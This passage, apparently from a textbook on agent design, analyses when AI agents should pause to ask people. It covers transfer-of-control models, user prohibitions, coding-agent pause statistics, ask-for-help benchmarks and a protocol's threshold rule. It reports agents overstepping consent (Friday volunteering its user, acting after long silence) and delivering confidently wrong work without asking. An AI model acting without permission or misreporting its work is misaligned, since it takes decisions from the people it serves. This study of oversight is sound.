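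The agent can also ask somebody else. Suppose the user in the invented example has a colleague whose decision is worth 8 points and who answers at a rate of 0.3 a minute. The colleague knows less than the user but replies three times as fast. The agent should then ask the user first, turn to the colleague after about 12 minutes, and decide for itself after 30. Because the colleague's decision is better than the agent's own, the agent stops waiting for the user sooner than before but waits longer before deciding for itself. The expected utility rises only from 8.3 to 8.4, and that figure subtracts nothing for interrupting a second person. Having someone else to ask helps much more when the agent's own decision is poor.

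The calculation excludes any answer the user gives after the agent has turned to the colleague, but she might reply in the thirteenth minute, while the colleague is still thinking. Scerri and colleagues leave out strategies that consult several people at once, so their model does not cover two answers that disagree. *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) describes a later design for many uncrewed aircraft and few people, in which a mobile agent carries the strategy around the group and either obtains a person's input or makes the decision itself.

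Each strategy also handles its decision in isolation. If Friday asks a user six questions at once, she will answer each more slowly, and all six time limits will be wrong. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge this, and also point out that if one Friday is about to postpone a meeting, another need not ask its own user about it. A BDI agent with several suspended intentions would have to estimate response times for all its open questions together.

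### When the agent must not take the decision back

The formula represents a person only as a decider whose choices tend to be better than the agent's. This works for predicting whether someone will be late, but not for a decision that belongs to the person however well they make it. Tambe's Friday might have judged his suitability as a speaker correctly, but it still should not have volunteered him.

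A very large penalty for acting without permission does not solve this. Suppose that in the invented example an unauthorised act is worth −990 instead of 6, and that the agent has no other fallback. A minute of waiting is now worth 100 points, and the loss from a further minute reaches 100 after 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days. If the user really answered at a rate of 0.1 a minute, the agent would almost certainly have heard from her long before then. But if she is in hospital and has not seen the message, the agent will act without permission on the fourth day.

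Electric Elves had a better solution, which the researchers added because users wanted more control. A user could forbid or require Friday to enter certain states or take certain actions in them. Some users forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime. Others required Friday to ask if they were in their offices when a meeting was due.

The policy must never choose a forbidden action, however much reward it would bring. To ensure this, the program gives each state three values: whether the agent might go on to break a prohibition, which requirements it is certain to meet, and its expected utility. It compares actions on the first value, then the second, and considers utility only to break ties. If a user has forbidden every action in some state, the program treats the state itself as forbidden, so Friday would avoid actions that could lead there.

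Scerri and colleagues prove that the resulting policy respects the prohibitions whenever possible. When it cannot, the agent can detect the conflict and tell the user. The proof relies on the model's list of states and the transitions between them, so if the program misclassifies "I can't approve this" as approval, it will treat its current state as permitted. Applying ten constraints collected from all the users eliminated 1,180 of 2,760 states and cut the time to compute a policy by 28 per cent.

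To stop Friday from acting alone in a given situation, users forbade every action except asking. Taken literally, this rule also forbids waiting, so Friday would have to repeat its question at every step until the user replied. When an act needs consent, the user should forbid only that act and leave the agent free to wait, postpone or ask someone else.

Suppose the hospital robot asks a nurse to confirm a patient's identity before it unlocks its medicine hatch, and the nurse does not reply. The robot still needs a time limit, because the patient may need the medicine soon. When the limit expires, it should call another nurse or return to the pharmacy with the hatch locked, rather than treat the silence as confirmation. The second nurse must have the authority to confirm the patient's identity, not just be likely to answer fastest.

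An act that the user can easily undo is less of a problem. Scerri and colleagues suggest, as future work, that an agent could make a reversible decision itself and let the user overturn it. Friday could provisionally reserve a room this way. Postponing a meeting is harder to reverse, because the other attendees may have filled the hour by the time the user objects.

Doing nothing can also be irreversible. If CALO needs Alice's consent to submit her paper and the deadline passes while she is on a plane, she misses the conference without having chosen to. A time limit on waiting for her answer can't fix this at the last minute, when CALO can only submit without consent or miss the deadline. CALO should have asked her earlier, while she could still answer, and also asked what to do if it couldn't reach her on the day. If she had replied "submit it anyway", CALO could have submitted the paper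 at the deadline with her consent.

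## Language-model agents: how often the agent stops and how often the user stops it

Electric Elves had ten regular users, but coding agents now have so many that researchers can count pauses started by the agent or the user over hundreds of thousands of sessions. These coding agents are not BDI agents, however, and pausing one is cruder than pausing a BDI agent.

A language-model agent consists of a large language model (a program trained to continue text) and a surrounding program called a harness. The model reads the user's request and everything that has happened since, then writes either a reply or a tool call, which is a command to do something such as open a file or run a test. The harness carries out the command, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. A turn is everything from the user's message to the agent's reply and may include dozens of tool calls.

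Most of these agents have no explicit store of intentions. The model may write that it will repair the login page and then run the tests, but the harness usually has no entry for either task that it could suspend, reorder or drop. A pause is therefore a break in a run of tool calls, which happens when the model stops to ask the user a question or the user stops the run. Afterwards, the model rereads the transcript to work out what to do next. These agents have no equivalent of CALO's suspend methods, so a half-finished change to a file stays that way unless the model happens to deal with it.

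### Language models inside the BDI loop

Some researchers have tried to join the two designs. Agiollo and Omicini sort existing systems by which part of a BDI agent machine learning supplies: beliefs, desires, intentions or actions. They include agents whose designers never mention BDI, if the agents' parts correspond to those of a BDI agent. For example, many language-model agents store a description of the world as text, which Agiollo and Omicini treat as a set of beliefs.

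The survey also discusses a warning by Ricci and colleagues about "eliminativism", which means leaving out beliefs, goals and intentions because a model can produce the behaviour without them. Agiollo and Omicini accept that this may be harmless in a simple system with few agents, but argue that it weakens the engineering of larger ones. Ricci and colleagues would instead keep the BDI loop and use a generative model at key steps, such as managing beliefs or goals.

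For an agent that has to pause, the second approach, a true hybrid, offers much more than relabelling. The BDI program could hold the suspended intention and its conditions for resuming, while the language model worded the question and interpreted the reply. Calling a model's text "beliefs" doesn't give an operator an entry to correct or a goal to suspend.

Language-model agents usually lack a reconsider function too. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tripwire* that a harness runs in turns, so the agent cannot revisit a decision until its current tool call returns. The delay hardly matters if the call opens a file, but if it moves a robot arm, someone may step in the way before the model runs again.

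Their remedy is to have the agent write a small program, called a tripwire, along with each call. The tripwire monitors the camera feeds while the robot moves and stops the robot when some condition holds, such as a person coming close. On a real robot, one check took 0.24 seconds on average and a full agent turn took 4.3 seconds, so the tripwire meets Cariani's condition that checking must take much less time than deliberating.

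In simulated kitchens where a person got in the way, the share of runs without contact rose from 61.3 to 81.3 per cent with the strongest movement policy, counting only scenes that could be solved with nobody there. The agent also had to think less often, 19.4 times per minute of robot time instead of 30.3. The simulation paused while the agent was thinking, which makes every method look better, but on two real tasks the robot succeeded in 25 of 40 trials with tripwires and in 5 with the ordinary harness.

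When the researchers kept the first tripwire unchanged throughout a run, the share of runs without contact returned to 61.3 per cent. Once an agent has dealt with what set off a trigger, it needs a different trigger. The platoon that might halt repeatedly for the same enemy has the same problem. The robot in these trials stops to reason on its own without asking anyone, though a designer could add a question as one of its responses.

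### Pauses in real coding sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of sessions between programmers and coding agents. An open-source tool from Entire.io lets developers log every prompt, reply and tool call, and links each session to the code they finally keep. The researchers gather these logs from public GitHub projects and remove personal details and passwords. The first release, in April 2026, had almost 6,000 sessions from just over 200 projects, with 63,000 user prompts and 355,000 tool calls. By September it had grown to about 18,000 sessions from 707 projects.

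The April analysis measures both kinds of pause only in sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in 1.4 per cent of turns, and users interrupted it in about 5 per cent. In the September version, the figures are about 3 and 4.5 per cent, with users still stopping the agent more often than it stopped itself. The rates hardly changed over the months that the September data cover, so the difference between the releases probably comes from a new mix of projects or a change in the counting, rather than from agents learning to ask more.

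In one published example of an interruption, a user asked the agent to update a README file, the page that introduces a project. The agent started running installation commands instead. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. In the example where the agent paused on its own, it did so to confirm which way of working the user preferred, and offered a set of options.

The first agent had misread a clear request. It presumably detected no uncertainty, so a rule to ask when uncertain would not have helped, and only someone watching could have caught the mistake.

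Users were also especially likely to interrupt when an agent finished planning. Some agents have a planning mode, in which they draw up a plan before changing any code. The command that ends this mode made up about 0.15 per cent of all tool calls in the September data, but it was the last call before 14.7 per cent of interruptions, about a hundred times its share. Some of these interruptions may be refusals of the plan the agent had just proposed, which would make them answers as much as interruptions. For a BDI agent, they suggest that users most want a say when the agent has chosen a plan but not yet started on it. Weighing the benefits of asking against its drawbacks pointed to much the same moment.

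Many more objections came after the agent had finished. In April, users answered 39 per cent of turns with a correction, a rejection or a report that the result didn't work. A language model applied these labels, and it correctly distinguished pushback from ordinary replies in 79 of 100 prompts that people had also labelled. The figure is therefore uncertain, but the error would have to be very large for questions to outnumber corrections.

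The developers in the dataset are early adopters who chose to publish their sessions, and about 16 per cent of the September sessions come from Entire.io's own project. If a user discards everything the agent did, the log never reaches the public project, so the dataset may leave out some of the sessions in which a timely question would have helped most.

### Anthropic's count of its own product

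Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the opposite result for the same agent. In a sample of 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Both became more common as tasks grew more complex, but the agent's questions increased faster. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

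Anthropic was measuring its own product, and it used its own model to judge how complex each task was and why each pause happened. Its researchers could not read the underlying sessions to check these judgments, for privacy reasons. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask questions about ambiguous tasks, and it uses the finding to recommend that other developers do the same. None of this makes the count wrong. Anthropic itself warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as the planning mode may affect the numbers.

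The reasons for pausing are more useful to a designer than the totals. These are the most common ones on each side.

| Why Claude Code stopped itself | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
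| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

An agent that lacks a password cannot continue without it, so it does not have to judge whether to ask. The stops for approval resemble those of TIGER's trucks. In the largest group of stops, the agent has two workable approaches and could pick one without asking. Whether it should ask depends on how much the user cares which one it picks, so the agent has to weigh the benefit of asking against the interruption.

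Of the users' reasons for interrupting, only the first seems like one that an earlier question from the agent might often have prevented. A question would not have stopped users from wanting to take over the testing, for example. Many interruptions had nothing to do with missing information, so having the agent ask more questions would not eliminate them.

A high rate of interruptions does not necessarily mean that the agent is doing badly. New users interrupted Claude Code in 5 per cent of turns and experienced ones in about 9 per cent. As users gained experience, the share of sessions in which they let the agent act without approving each step also rose, from about 20 per cent to over 40 per cent. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check every action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Another possible explanation is that experienced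 users give it harder tasks.

### Why the counts disagree

The two studies report fairly similar interruption rates and differ mainly in how often the agent asks. Baumann and colleagues call this gap surprising but don't explain it. Their users are a small and unusual group, but how each study defines a question may matter as much. Their example of an agent's pause uses AskUserQuestion, a special tool for asking. If they counted only calls to that tool, they would have missed questions the agent asked in ordinary replies, such as "Shall I update the tests as well?" Anthropic's categories include stops to offer a choice or to get test results, which suggests a broader count.

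Even with an agreed definition, the question rate would not show whether the questions were well chosen. Suppose that in five of 100 turns, the user knows a fact that would change the agent's work. One agent asks only in those five turns, while another asks in five other turns and guesses in the five that matter. Both have a question rate of 5 per cent, but the second has interrupted the user five times unnecessarily and may have made five mistakes.

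To tell these agents apart, a researcher would have to know what the user could have contributed in the turns where the agent didn't ask. Session logs rarely contain that information. Corrections give a hint, but many concern plain errors, like the misread README request, that no question would have prevented. The usage data can therefore suggest which triggers a BDI agent should have and when people tend to step in, but measuring how well an agent chooses its questions requires tasks in which the missing facts are known in advance.

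### Tests with facts left out

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether agents ask for help by withholding information they need. With complete information, leading agents passed between 75 and 89 per cent of the tasks. When information was missing and they had to decide for themselves whether to ask, they passed between 4 and 24 per cent. Typically, an agent that failed asked nothing, formed a wrong belief and confidently delivered work that looked plausible. These results date from April 2026, and newer models may do better.

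The tasks were designed to require an answer from a person, so a pass rate of 4 per cent is a poor guide to ordinary work, where many requests are complete. The contrast between the two conditions is still strong evidence that the agents could do the work but lacked a fact they could have got by asking.

An agent could raise its score on such a test by asking about everything. To prevent that, the benchmark uses a measure called ASK-F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's questions that were needed) with recall (the share of the needed questions that it asked). In the usual definition of an F1 score,

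F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose four facts are missing. An agent that asks 20 questions and covers all four has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.2, so its score is 0.33. An agent that asks three questions, all of them needed, scores 0.86, and one that never asks scores zero.

The researchers also used this score as a reward in training. A model with 32 billion parameters got better at choosing its questions and completing its tasks, and the gains carried over to other kinds of work. The weakness therefore depends at least partly on training.

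A score of this kind treats all missing facts alike, although one may decide the whole task and another hardly affect it. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes Ask2Decide, a benchmark that accounts for this difference. Its tasks are planning problems that a solver can work out exactly. Only a person knows some of the facts, and the solver computes how much each one could change the best decision. This measure is close to the benefit in Fleming and Cohen's test, but it is calculated from the true facts instead of the agent's estimates. The benchmark also compares each agent's plans with what it achieves when it has all the information, so that poor planning isn't mistaken for a failure to ask.

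When an agent doesn't ask for help in such a test, it may have failed to notice that information was missing, or it may have noticed and guessed anyway. The first failure calls for better detection of missing information, and the second for a stronger reason to ask. HiL-Bench's account of confident failure suggests that not noticing is the main problem, but pass rates alone can't establish this.

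*DelegationBench* (2026) comes closer to separating them, because it reports a model's judgement about what it should do and, separately, what the model then does. It distinguishes between acting, asking for permission, asking for missing information, and refusing. Each of its 48 matched pairs of scenarios varies one factor: the scope of the task, the stakes, whether the action can be reversed, or how visible it is. In a hypothetical pair where an agent is about to delete a file that has a backup in only one version, an agent that always asks or never asks would miss the difference.

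The benchmark tested ten models from five families in 7,800 evaluations. When the scenario explicitly stated the rules for asking, the models followed them almost perfectly, with a balanced accuracy between 97.3 and 100 per cent. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for each kind of correct response, so a model can't score well by always giving the same one. The gaps between judgement and action appeared when the scenario left unclear how much the user had delegated, which the benchmark paper describes as the normal case in practice.

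The models were quite able to hold back and ask when someone had told them when to do so. This supports using permission rules like those of TIGER's supervisor for situations that people have foreseen.

The benchmark also tested what happened after a model asked. A plain "yes" settled simple requests for permission 97.5 per cent of the time but was far less reliable for mixed questions. If an agent asks, "May I send the report, and should it go to the whole team?", a "yes" could answer the first part or both. A designer can avoid much of this ambiguity by having the agent ask for one thing at a time.

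A BDI agent has an advantage in detecting gaps in its information because its plans have explicit context conditions. If its program distinguishes "false" from "unknown", it can detect that it has no information about a condition that a promising plan depends on. The delivery robot, for example, can detect that it has no belief either way about the workshop door. It could also log each unknown condition and whether it asked, so that its designer could tell the two failures apart. However, it can detect gaps only in conditions that somebody wrote into a plan. A language model has no such list, but it may detect a gap that no programmer foresaw.

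### A rule with fixed thresholds

Some designers have written general rules for the decision to ask. One example is OpenIntent's *RFC-0025* (2026), part of a protocol for autonomous agents. In OpenIntent, an intent is a piece of work that a server records with its status and history, which gives the agent something like a stored intention outside the model. When the agent requests input, the intent changes from active to suspended, then back to active when an operator replies. During the suspension, the agent keeps its claim on the work, and programs that clear stale tasks must leave the intent alone.

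Each request has its own identifier, as CALO's requests should have had, and the server rejects a reply that doesn't match the current request. The agent can also specify the type of answer it needs, such as yes or no or a choice from a list, and the server rejects any other type. Each request can have a time limit and a fallback. In one example, an agent asks whether to refund $499.99 and treats an hour without a reply as "deny". The protocol also lets a programmer set the fallback to "approve", in which case the agent would treat the lack of a reply as approval.

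Before asking, the agent should apply a rule that takes three numbers between 0 and 1: its confidence in its own answer, the risk of acting alone, and how reversible the action is.

| Result | Condition | Does the agent ask? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Confidence at least 0.85, risk at most 0.20 and reversibility at least 0.50 | No |
| Request input | Moderate uncertainty | Yes |
| Require input | Confidence below 0.50 or risk above 0.50 | Yes |
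| Defer | Risk at least 0.80 or reversibility at most 0.10 | No |

A risk of 0.80 or more satisfies both of the last two conditions, but the agent should ask under "require input" and not under "defer". The outcome depends on which condition the program checks first, and neither the specification nor the accompanying guide, OpenIntent's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL)*, gives the order. If "require input" came first, the risk condition for deferring would never have any effect, so the designers probably meant "defer" to come first.

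The order decides what happens in the guide's longest example, an agent that handles refunds. For a refund above 1,000 dollars, the agent sets confidence to 0.4, risk to 0.8 and reversibility to 0.5. If "require input" comes first, it asks an operator. If "defer" comes first, the program continues without asking and approves the refund only if confidence is at least 0.85, so a customer owed 1,500 dollars would be refused without anyone reviewing the case.

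Neither document explains what an agent should do when the result is "defer". The name suggests that the agent should hold off on the action until someone takes charge of it. But a shorter example in the guide has the agent act by itself whenever the rule's result for "should I ask?" is no. If "defer" comes first, a program copied from that example would act alone in the cases that the rule classes as too risky. A programmer should therefore test for "defer" by name and give it its own branch.

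The example also handles small refunds oddly. Below 100 dollars, it sets confidence to 0.9 and risk to 0.3. That risk is above the limit of 0.20 for acting alone, so the agent presumably asks about a 20-dollar refund. Between 100 and 1,000 dollars, its confidence of 0.4 makes it ask every time. The example agent never approves a refund without an operator, although its last line was evidently written to allow that.

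The thresholds are design choices, and OpenIntent presents no data showing that 0.85 works better than 0.75. The right value would depend on what the agent does and how accurate its estimates are. An overconfident agent, like the delivery robot looking for the engineer, would pass the confidence test too easily. If a programmer supplies no estimates, the agent defaults to full confidence, no risk and complete reversibility, so it acts without asking. A more cautious default would make it ask until someone supplied estimates.

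The rule also has no term for whether the operator is likely to know the answer, or for how many questions she has already had that morning. Fleming and Cohen's inequality includes both, though it needs more estimates. OpenIntent's *RFC-0026* (2026), dated one day later, adds repeated notices and a way to pass the question to somebody else, much as a transfer-of-control strategy would. Before that, an unanswered request simply timed out.

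OpenIntent's event log may be more useful to a designer than its thresholds. The server records every result of the rule, including decisions not to ask, which session logs like those in SWE-chat omit. A designer could sample the cases in which the agent did not ask, have an operator review them, and count how often the operator knew something that would have changed the outcome. If that happened often at a confidence of 0.9, the threshold of 0.85 would be too low for that agent.
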